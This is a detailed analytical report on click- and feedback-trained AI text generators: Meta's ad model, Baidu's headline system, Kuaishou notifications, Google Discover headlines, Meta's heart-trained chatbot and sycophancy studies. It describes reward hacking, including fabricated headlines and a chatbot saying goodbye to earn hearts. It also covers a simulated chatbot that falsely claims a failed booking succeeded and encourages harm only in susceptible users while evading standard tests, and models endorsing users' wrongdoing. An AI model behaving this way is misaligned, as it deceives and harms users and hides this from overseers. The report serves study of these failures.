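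The median winner in the Chartbeat data had a click-through rate 23 percent above its test's average. The winner's curse inflates that figure, because Hagar and colleagues kept only tests with a statistically clear winner. It is still far larger than the effect of any general trait, which suggests that a headline's success depends mostly on how well it suits its story and audience. Success can also depend on the day. When sites repeated a test with the same headlines, the winner changed 26 percent of the time in tests of two headlines and 44 percent in tests of four. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, and others may have come from a different mix of readers.

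*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* casts more doubt on a general preference for negative news. Across more than 150,000 tests on 398 news platforms, it reports no average effect of negative language, but large differences between platforms that neither their content nor their structure explained. Five further experiments with 8,369 people indicated that the effect depends on what readers want from the news. These results are better evidence of what readers in general prefer than the Upworthy studies are. Upworthy's hundreds of millions of views make the estimate for Upworthy precise, but they all come from a single outlet, whose readers may not be typical.

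Even Upworthy's audience kept changing, because many readers arrived through links that friends had shared. Its staff believed that a popular article about a celebrity could temporarily fill a test with the celebrity's admirers. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found lasting differences in how strongly they favoured negative stories. A click count doesn't show these differences, and it gives the most weight to the people who click most.

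Robertson and colleagues also found that publishing a story one standard deviation later in Upworthy's history lowered the odds of a click by about 27 percent, roughly twenty times the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in negative words. They suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new to readers. The audience also changed over those years, which may explain part of the decline.

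### Why a small advantage can still matter

When an audience is large, a small difference in click-through rate can bring many more readers. Shulman and colleagues calculate that if the *Post*'s 70 million monthly visitors each read three stories, raising the click-through rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent would bring more than 200,000 additional readers. For a model, it matters more that small advantages can accumulate over rounds of selection.

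Suppose 20 percent of a model's headlines contain a negative word, and such a headline gets more clicks than a similar one without a negative word about 54 percent of the time, as at Upworthy. Choosing the most-clicked of every five headlines raises the negative share to only about 23 percent. If the operator then retrains the model so that its headlines are negative as often as the winners were, the next round starts from 23 percent. The share passes 50 percent in the eighth round and reaches about 61 percent after ten.

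This calculation assumes that retraining copies the winners' share exactly and that the advantage never fades, but Upworthy's readers may have tired of its style. On a site whose readers avoid negative headlines, the same process would make those headlines rarer. An operator who trains one model on clicks from many sites could end up applying the largest audience's tastes to all the others.

### After the click

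A click is immediate, but trust and return visits develop over weeks. The Upworthy archive includes daily totals of visitors and new visitors for the whole site, but it doesn't track individuals, so researchers can't use it to link a return visit to a headline. To measure how headline style affects return visits, a site would have to show each reader one style for several weeks and compare how often readers of each style came back.

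There is reason to think a site gains little from misleading people who visit it repeatedly. In the rational model of behaviour that Banerjee and Urminsky's draft describes, these readers learn to discount the site's headlines. Ordinary headline tests end too soon to detect this. At the *Post*, a test without a clear winner stopped after 20 minutes, and the version with the most clicks per view stayed up.

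Wording that attracts readers can also differ from wording that keeps them reading. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* summarizes research in which more certain language increased likes and shares, but people were less likely to keep reading when the text evoked emotions that made them feel certain.

To study what readers learn, Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, varied how strongly freelance professionals were rewarded for attracting attention when they wrote about scientific findings, then showed their texts to readers online. Stronger rewards led the writers to convey less information, but not to make more false statements. Readers became more likely to ask for further information, and interested readers ended up knowing more. But most readers did not ask, so they saw only the less informative text.

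## Do models trained on clicks become sensational or false?

Training a model on clicks can make it write false headlines. The clearest evidence is an offline test in which Baidu's researchers removed the training reward for faithfulness to the article. Companies that have tested click-trained models on real users report more clicks, but the main published tests don't include how often the texts were false or sensational. In experiments with simulated audiences, one model made more false claims after training and another made fewer.

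In the Upworthy tests, editors wrote every candidate headline, so clicks could only select among headlines an editor was willing to publish. Training removes that limit, because a model can learn to write things no editor would have proposed. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) treats clickbait as an extreme case of ordinary engaging writing, in which legitimate cues become too strong for the story. If this is right, a model could start producing clickbait just by doing more of what already gets clicks.

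### Meta's ad writer

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations of ads that Facebook advertisers have written. The advertiser chooses up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best. An early model behind the tool learned to imitate curated examples of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

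The training data came from advertisers who had tested several human-written texts with the same image and the same target audience. Meta turned these tests into about 7 million pairs that differed only in the main text, each text with at least 2,000 views. A reward model learned to predict which text in a pair had the higher click-through rate, using the same formula as Baidu's. Meta then trained a version of Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, to maximize

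reward model's score − β × divergence − α × length.

The second term penalizes AdLlama for moving far from the model that training started with, as measured by KL divergence. The third term counters the model's tendency to write ads that are too long. The constants β and α set the strength of each penalty.

The reward model picked the better text in only about 57 percent of new pairs. If scores and click rates are jointly normal, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, so the score explains roughly 5 percent of the variation in measured click rates among texts for the same ad. A model trained hard against such a weak predictor can easily exploit its mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues trained for too long, the score kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive. They attribute this to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving its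 purpose. To avoid it, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human ratings to help choose a version of AdLlama.

In the live test, which ran for ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Those with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the others, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95 percent confidence interval for this increase from just under 1 percent to about 13 percent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

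These advertisers also created 18.5 percent more variations, which suggests they liked the suggestions better. More variations give the delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that selection rather than from better writing.

The study measured clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations. It did not measure purchases, which Jiang and colleagues considered too rare to be a reliable signal, or the truthfulness and tone of the ads. AdLlama's extra clicks could therefore have come from clearer offers, exaggerated ones or both. The advertiser's approval is a partial safeguard, since a shop owner knows whether the sale in the ad exists, but the owner also profits from some exaggeration.

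Researchers at other companies have worked on making models follow clicks more closely. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that weights each training pair by its gain in clicks and the confidence in that gain. This reduces the effect of chance on training, but it also makes the model follow clicks more closely when readers click more on exaggerated text.

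### Baidu's headline system

Baidu's system, GESE ("Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit"), is more informative because its designers did build in a measure of faithfulness and then tested what happened without it. Its generator, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first learns from 30,000 examples to write a set of different headlines at once. The click reward model then guides the generator's further training. The reward model takes in the headline, its context, and surface features such as length and punctuation density. Once the headlines are live, the bandit drops the weak ones, and the ranking model uses data such as age, education, estimated spending and recent interests to choose among the rest for each user.

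During the training on rewards, each headline receives the score

U = predicted clicks + λ₁ × length score + λ₂ × faithfulness + λ₃ × novelty.

A separate model scores faithfulness by checking whether the headline is safe and consistent with the facts. A headline that passes gets 1, and one that fails gets a penalty. Novelty measures how far the wording differs from the editors' headline. The set's total reward is the average U of its headlines plus a bonus for variety. Chen and colleagues call faithfulness a hard constraint, but the formula only adds it to the other terms. A false headline with a high enough predicted click score could in principle still outscore a true one, although the system caps the click score.

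As Chen and colleagues describe the system, faithfulness counts only during training, and the bandit and the ranking model select headlines by clicks alone. If each candidate independently had a 10 percent chance of being false, and false headlines always got more clicks than true ones, a false headline would win 41 percent of contests among five candidates. The real share could be far lower, but nobody has reported it, because the live test did not measure faithfulness.

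The ranking model could also show sensational headlines mostly to the people who respond to them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a group of users who prefer headlines that arouse curiosity over informative ones. The average headline on the site might then look restrained even though some readers see almost nothing but teasers.

In the live test, a simpler version of the system raised the click-through rate by 2.28 percent and time spent by 0.60 percent, slightly less than the full system did. This version had the reward-trained generator and a bandit algorithm but no personal ranking. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error for their live results.

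### What happened without the faithfulness reward

Chen and colleagues then retrained the generator without some of its rewards and scored the results offline on 50,000 articles and videos. In the table, the click score is the reward model's prediction. Another model scores faithfulness by checking whether the source material implies the headline. The last column measures how much wording the headline shares with the editors' version.

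| Version of the generator | Predicted click score | Faithfulness | Overlap with editors' headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.16 | 75.66 | 44.09 |
| Full system | 11.38 | 80.17 | 30.92 |
| Without faithfulness reward | 12.79 | 47.32 | 11.65 |
| Without variety bonus | 11.29 | 79.32 | 31.06 |
| Without either | 12.86 | 44.32 | 10.86 |

Removing the faithfulness reward raised the predicted click score by 12 percent and cut faithfulness by 41 percent. Without that reward, the generator was much less faithful than even the lowest-scoring of the three large general-purpose models in the same comparison, which scored 62.31 with no training on Baidu's clicks. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that the generator produced clickbait or invented content. They do not report how much of each, so the result shows that faithfulness fell but not how sensational the text became.

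With the faithfulness reward in place, training on clicks did not make the headlines less faithful, at least by the two measures used. The full system scored higher than the imitation model on both, and it kept 61 percent of the unconstrained version's gain in predicted clicks.

Readers never saw the unconstrained headlines, so nobody knows whether those headlines would have attracted more clicks. The reward model may have scored them highly only by mistake, because they were unlike anything in its logs, as happens in extremal Goodhart. The full system's faithfulness is also uncertain. It was trained against one automatic checker and scored well on another, but if both checkers miss the same kind of falsehood, training could make that kind more common without lowering the score.

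### Does longer reading time rule out clickbait?

Chen and colleagues argue that the rise in dwell time confirms that their headlines match the articles and are not just clickbait. Whether it does depends on what they measured as dwell time, which they do not define.

If the 0.87 percent rise in reading time refers to the average per click, the argument has some force, because readers stayed slightly longer even though more of them came. If it refers to total reading time, the result counts against the argument. The click-through rate rose by 2.57 percent and the number of what the team calls effective impressions by 0.79 percent. If the click-through rate is based on those impressions, total clicks rose by about 3.4 percent. The average time per click would then have fallen by about 2.4 percent, and the additional clicks would have added only about a quarter of the usual reading time per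 click.

Short visits would not prove deception either, because a better headline also attracts people who are only mildly interested in the subject and may leave early without feeling cheated.

Averages can also hide a small number of misleading headlines. Suppose 3 percent of clicks go to such headlines and those readers leave after half the usual time. Average reading time falls by only 1.5 percent, which a slight improvement in the other headlines would offset.

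Most importantly, dwell time does not measure the reactions of people who do not click. At a click-through rate of 2 percent, 98 of every 100 people who see the headline "City water supply poisoned" never open the article that would correct it.

### Why Kuaishou held back

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou considered using clicks to train the model that writes its notifications, but decided against it for the time being. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes notifications in several styles, such as suspense, emotion and practical advice, and a reward model that picks the one likely to get the most clicks. The team also explored using the reward model to train the writing model directly, but found that clicks depended heavily on celebrity names and specific numbers. They concluded that training would amplify this preference until the model invented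 details, which they considered unacceptable in notifications. Their account supports Baidu's result, but they give no figures.

Kuaishou's live system therefore uses clicks mainly to select, but it also learns from past notifications that pass several filters. These require, for example, that at least half of the viewers watched the video for a long time and that fewer than 1 percent reacted with dislike. In a test lasting several days, the click-through rate on the replaced notifications rose by 14.08 percent. The number of daily users rose by 0.067 percent, which gives no sign that people were switching the app off in annoyance.

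Bie and colleagues provide rare but rough evidence about tone. They compared the styles of notifications from the generator before and after it was trained on past notifications, using the same reward model to pick winners by predicted clicks. Among the texts that beat the older system's version, suspense stayed at about 14 percent, while practical advice grew from 4 to 11 percent. But practical notifications can still exaggerate, and Bie and colleagues did not measure how many did.

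### Simulated customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, counted misleading texts, though they used language models as the audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. In every prompt, they told the model to stay faithful to its source.

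For each source, the model wrote two texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people, each from a short biography, who chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. These choices are closer to purchases and approval than to clicks, because the simulated people read each text in full before choosing.

El and Zou used the choices to train the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the text that the majority preferred and the reasoning that led to it, and the training discards the other text. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of both texts. Each model went through its training examples once. Choosing the better of two texts is about the weakest selection possible, with a divergence of at most 0.19 nats before retraining.

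A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked texts about 1,024 new sources per task. The table gives the percentage that it flagged.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
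| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in social posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The flagged share rose in nine of the ten rows, all except disinformation in Llama's social posts. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14 percent with text feedback, but only from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Chance could easily produce that difference if the texts are independent samples. Only the changes in social media disinformation are large enough to stand out on their own. With text feedback, Qwen went from about 17 flagged posts to 49, and Llama from about 80 to 57. The other rises are more persuasive as a group than individually,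 although the two training methods share the same starting point and are not independent tests.

"Disinformation" here means only a number or statistic that GPT-4o flagged as missing from the source. The check would miss a false claim without a number, such as "City water supply poisoned". In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing. The untrained model gave no death toll, while the trained model wrote 80. The audience may have rewarded specific figures, much as Kuaishou's users did, and a model that states more figures has more chances to get one wrong. This might explain why Qwen, which started with few errors, made more of them, but it would not explain Llama's improvement.

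### Checking the abstract against the tables

In their abstract, El and Zou pair each gain in performance with a rise in harm, but two of the three pairs combine results from different training runs.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Run with that gain | Harm in the abstract | Run with that harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback |
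| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more harmful encouragement | Qwen, text feedback |

In sales, the run with the 6.3 percent gain had only 5.7 percent more misrepresentation. In elections, the run with the 4.9 percent gain had 26.2 percent more disinformation and 8.5 percent more populism. With the corrected pairs, the trade-off looks weaker in sales and mixed in elections, while the social media pair is unchanged.

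A gain of 7.5 percent means the trained model won 57.5 percent of its contests against the untrained one, where 50 percent would be a tie. El and Zou did not measure sales revenue, votes or total engagement.

### What the simulation can and cannot establish

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education level, income and place of residence. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation and populist language rose in every run, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in social posts rose from 2.70 to 4.79 percent for Qwen with text feedback, but fell for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning and for Llama with both methods. Whether training increases harm therefore depends on the type of harm, the model, the training method and the audience.

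Neither audience saw the original product description or article, so neither could penalize a plausible but made-up claim. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may penalize fabricated information. Real customers can also return a product that doesn't match its description.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the audience's choices. Sales training hardly helped Qwen win (it won 50.1 and 50.5 percent of contests under the two methods), yet its misrepresentation rate rose. The rise could be chance or a side effect of training a model on its own writing. The experiment had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen texts, which would have separated the effect of selection from that of retraining.

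The automatic grader, GPT-4o, adds some uncertainty. Human annotators checked 100 examples, 20 for each kind of harm, and agreed with it on 88. That sample is too small to show whether GPT-4o wrongly flags 1 or 2 percent of honest texts, which would matter when it flags fewer than 5 percent in total.

El and Zou tested one result on people by showing 38 participants pairs of sales descriptions for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent in the simulation. The significance calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than reported. Still, the simulated audience seems to have predicted real preferences reasonably well.

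This check measured people's preferences and did not test honesty. It suggests that deception contributed little to the gain, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches, and at that rate one would expect one or two misleading descriptions among the 49. A slight decline in honesty is harder for an operator to notice when the model is also improving in ways that customers appreciate.

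Both models in the experiment have 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model would follow the instruction to stay faithful more reliably or find subtler ways to please the audience.

### Automatic headlines in Google Discover

False machine-written headlines have already reached the public, most visibly in Google Discover. In December 2025 Google called its machine-written headlines a small experiment. A month later it called them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", according to 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*. When one of the site's own articles explained that a new type of wireless charger would not make most phones charge faster, Discover gave it the false headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels".

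In a worse case, Discover showed the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" above a link to a PCMag article that reported the opposite, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). Hollister (2026), in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, adds that the PCMag article warned readers about misleading headlines on the subject.

Nobody has shown that click selection caused these errors. A simpler explanation is the way Google makes the titles. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that the software combines several outlets' coverage of a topic into one title and places it above a single outlet's story. This can mix up details from different articles. In the first test, the titles were also only about four words long, which left little room for a qualification such as "don't expect".

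Many of the titles also seem too dull to have been chosen for clicks. Hollister lists "Microsoft developers using AI" and "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut", which replaced a headline about sharper text and more accurate colours. A system that had learned from clicks would probably have kept those more interesting details. But The Decoder describes some of the rewrites as more provocative than the originals.

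These examples are also weak evidence of how common the errors are. Journalists collected them because they were bad, and Hollister's employer, the parent company of The Verge, is suing Google over advertising technology. Hollister also found a misleading human-written headline in the same feed, which promised a free game download when the publisher was giving away only one copy. A fair comparison would take a random sample of machine-written and human-written headlines and check each against its article.

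Google's remark about user satisfaction suggests a form of version selection, applied to a whole feature. But Google has not said what it measured, which could be survey answers, clicks, return visits or a mixture. Even if clicks contributed to Google's decision to keep the feature, they may not have influenced the wording of any title.

Google linked a separate test in its search results more explicitly to engagement. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search* reports that Google told The Verge its aims included matching titles to queries and "facilitating engagement with web content". The test took a headline joking that Microsoft was rebranding Copilot in typical Microsoft fashion and replaced it with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". CJR reports that Google has no plans to release the feature, though it will run similar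 experiments and conducts tens of thousands of live tests a year. The aim of increasing engagement does not show that the system learned its wording from clicks.

Machine-written text in Discover may soon become more common. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports job listings for teams that generate and recommend such content. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the same month, Google told other websites to have people check their AI-written titles before publication. Discover's own titles come with a warning that AI can make mistakes, but in January readers had to tap "See more" to find it.

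### Has anyone measured drift in a live system?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how a click-trained system's text changes over months of use. Meta trained AdLlama in a single round on past results from human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues suggested repeatedly feeding the results of machine-written ads back into training, but had not done so. Baidu reported one set of averages, Kuaishou's test lasted several days, and El and Zou trained each model once.

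The only observation over time is one journalist's impression of Discover on his own phone. Hollister saw fewer examples of blatant clickbait in January 2026 than in December. By then Google had loosened the limit on length and was showing more original headlines, so the change is not evidence about the effect of clicks.

Results from a single round don't reliably predict the long-run effect, because a small advantage can grow over several rounds or fade as readers tire of the style. Researchers have to measure repeatedly to find out which happens.

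This would not be difficult to measure. An operator could keep a copy of the first model, have it and the current model write headlines for the same new articles, and ask editors to rate them without knowing which model wrote which. Detecting a rise in sensational headlines from 20 to 25 percent, with 80 percent power at 5 percent significance, would take about 1,100 headlines from each model. By comparison, Baidu used 8 million pairs of headlines to train its reward model on what people click.

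## What does a chatbot learn from its users' reactions?

A chatbot trained on users' reactions learns to write whatever tends to come just before a reaction. That can be a correct answer, but also a cheerful tone or a goodbye. Researchers at Meta found all three in replies that users of the Meta AI chatbot had marked with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the chatbot on those hearts and tested the result on real users.

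Companies usually train chatbots on the judgments of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not want the same things as everyday users. Users' reactions also cost almost nothing to collect.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check that link, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. Users who marked a 10 percentage point higher share of replies with a heart had 8 percent higher odds of staying active. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions went with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-down reactions with 7 percent lower odds.

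The comparison controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that hearts make people come back, because people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts did make people come back, the most successful model in Meta's live test would, by this estimate, raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02 percent, since it raised the share of replies with hearts by 0.028 percentage points.

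### Learning from one message in a thousand

Users give a heart to only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9 percent of the time but useless for choosing between replies. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of 1 million examples in which 10 percent had hearts. Unless they repeated some examples, they would have needed about 100 million messages to collect those 100,000 hearts.

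Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and a label y, which was 1 for a heart and 0 otherwise. A reward model built on a small version of Llama 3 learned to estimate the probability p of a heart by minimizing

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The loss is small when p is high for replies that got hearts and low for the rest. Hearts are about a hundred times more common in the training set than in real use, so the estimates come out far too high. This doesn't affect which of two replies scores higher.

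It is harder to tell why a user gave a heart. Baidu and Meta's ad team trained their reward models on pairs of texts for the same article or ad, but each heart came from a separate conversation. A user who has just thanked the chatbot may give its next reply a heart regardless of what it says. In later conversations, the chatbot's reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85 percent of the time. The reward model for ads was right only 57 percent of the time, but comparing two texts for the same ad is more difficult.

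Han and colleagues tested whether unpaired examples were good enough by randomly discarding one reply from each pair in a public dataset. Accuracy at choosing the better reply fell by only 3 percent. However, random discarding ensures that the user's message gives no clue to the label, so the test left out the main difficulty with real conversations, where the message often does give a clue.

The label 0 is also ambiguous, because someone who gets a correct answer about a tax form and closes the app leaves the same record as someone who gets a wrong answer and gives up. Hearts were most common in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot, so the reward model learned what earns hearts mainly from those uses.

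It predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

### The live test

Meta trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it toward the reply with the highest reward, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

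Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model therefore did not directly score the replies that were competing for hearts.

Meta then randomly assigned each user to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with Meta's offline tests of helpfulness and safety.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
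| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users leave only about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so these gains amount to about 97 extra hearts per million for the moderate version and 280 for the aggressive one. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 1 to 19 percent and from 19 to 37 percent, respectively. The real uncertainty is larger, because the intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

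The helpfulness score fell by about 5 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The formula that Baidu's reward model uses to turn scores into chances of winning implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52 percent of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56 percent. The loss of quality is noticeable, but most comparisons would still be close.

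Safety violations rose by about 1.3 percentage points in both versions. Users rarely give a heart to a chatbot's refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this made little difference.

### How "bye" became a way to earn hearts

Users often put a heart on the last message of a conversation, and last messages tend to contain goodbyes. As a result, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data, though users may not have been reacting to the word itself.

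The reward model gave such messages high scores, so training made them more common, even when the user was not leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. This is causal Goodhart, the same mistake as adding numbers to every headline because headlines with numbers did well.

Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the rise in messages containing it, from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, would bring only about 2 percent more hearts, compared with the 28 percent more that Meta observed. Most of the increase must have come from other changes that were harder to spot than the extra goodbyes.

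The habit had also begun in the moderate version. Its use of "bye" rose about 60 percent as much as the aggressive version's, though it gained about a third as many hearts. But Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes in its conversations and classed it as free of visible reward hacking.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies, such as whether the user needed anything else. Training for reactions therefore made the chatbot more likely to close conversations. Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted, but nothing in their results suggests that conversations got longer. Training on time spent would probably encourage more follow-up questions, because they invite another message.

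As a possible remedy, Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for heart reactions only when the reply scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores.

### Warmth is different from sycophancy

Han and colleagues measured tone with an automatic classifier, which scored the replies as more positive after training. When the researchers read the replies, they also noticed more cheerful language and exclamation marks. The average length changed by no more than 2 percent. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

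The experiment is good evidence that training on hearts makes a chatbot warmer, but it didn't measure whether the chatbot also became more sycophantic. That would have meant testing whether it agreed with more false claims or more often took the user's side in a dispute. Warmth isn't enough to show sycophancy, because a cold reply can endorse a terrible plan and a warm one can disagree with the user. One reply that the reward model scored highly told a user, affectionately and in slang, to leave "the thug life" behind.

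*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when it gave them false information. A reward model that favours warmth and can't detect falsehoods could make such errors more convincing.

### What if some users reward harm?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a more dangerous kind of feedback, in which users reward replies that mislead or harm them. A small Llama 3 model talked to users played by language models, and these simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made the approved replies more likely and the others less likely, and the new model then began another round.

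In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. In another scenario, users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The original model almost never encouraged them, but it began to do so more often within a few rounds of training.

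Williams and colleagues then made the therapy scenario more realistic by letting only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent and rewarded good advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and treated the rest properly. It learned to do this even when the notes contained no explicit statement that those users were gullible.

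This happens because training rewards the model for approval, and it can win approval from both groups only by telling them apart and treating them differently. The harm is also hard to detect, because at most 2 percent of all conversations contain it. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored no worse than the original.

Safeguards during training had mixed results. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

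The experiments show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and the models they trained are now old. They also cite another study, in which training on human participants' ratings led models to mislead those participants about factual and programming questions.

Later work suggests that a chatbot can adapt to a particular user without retraining. MIT EECS (2026) reports that context from long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's viewpoints. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes a test of eight models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut delusion-affirming replies by 73.8 percent. Because the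 users were simulated, the result doesn't show that the instruction would protect real people.

### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on 11,587 prompts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They counted only replies that took a clear position, and measured the share that endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

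The prompts included 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Models endorsed the user's action 48 percent more than people did, who endorsed it 39 percent of the time. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases. The remaining 6,560 prompts described potentially harmful acts such as forging a signature, and models endorsed these in 47 percent of cases.

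Overall, models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, because it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. It can't be a ratio for the Reddit posts, since the human rate there was zero by design.

The rates also leave out replies that took no clear position. For the harmful acts, the median model's rate was based on 1,432 of the 6,560 prompts. If the rest were neutral, a typical model endorsed the act in about 10 percent of all its replies, which is much less than half but still worrying when the user proposes forgery.

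### How agreement affects users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict like those on Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism.

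| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

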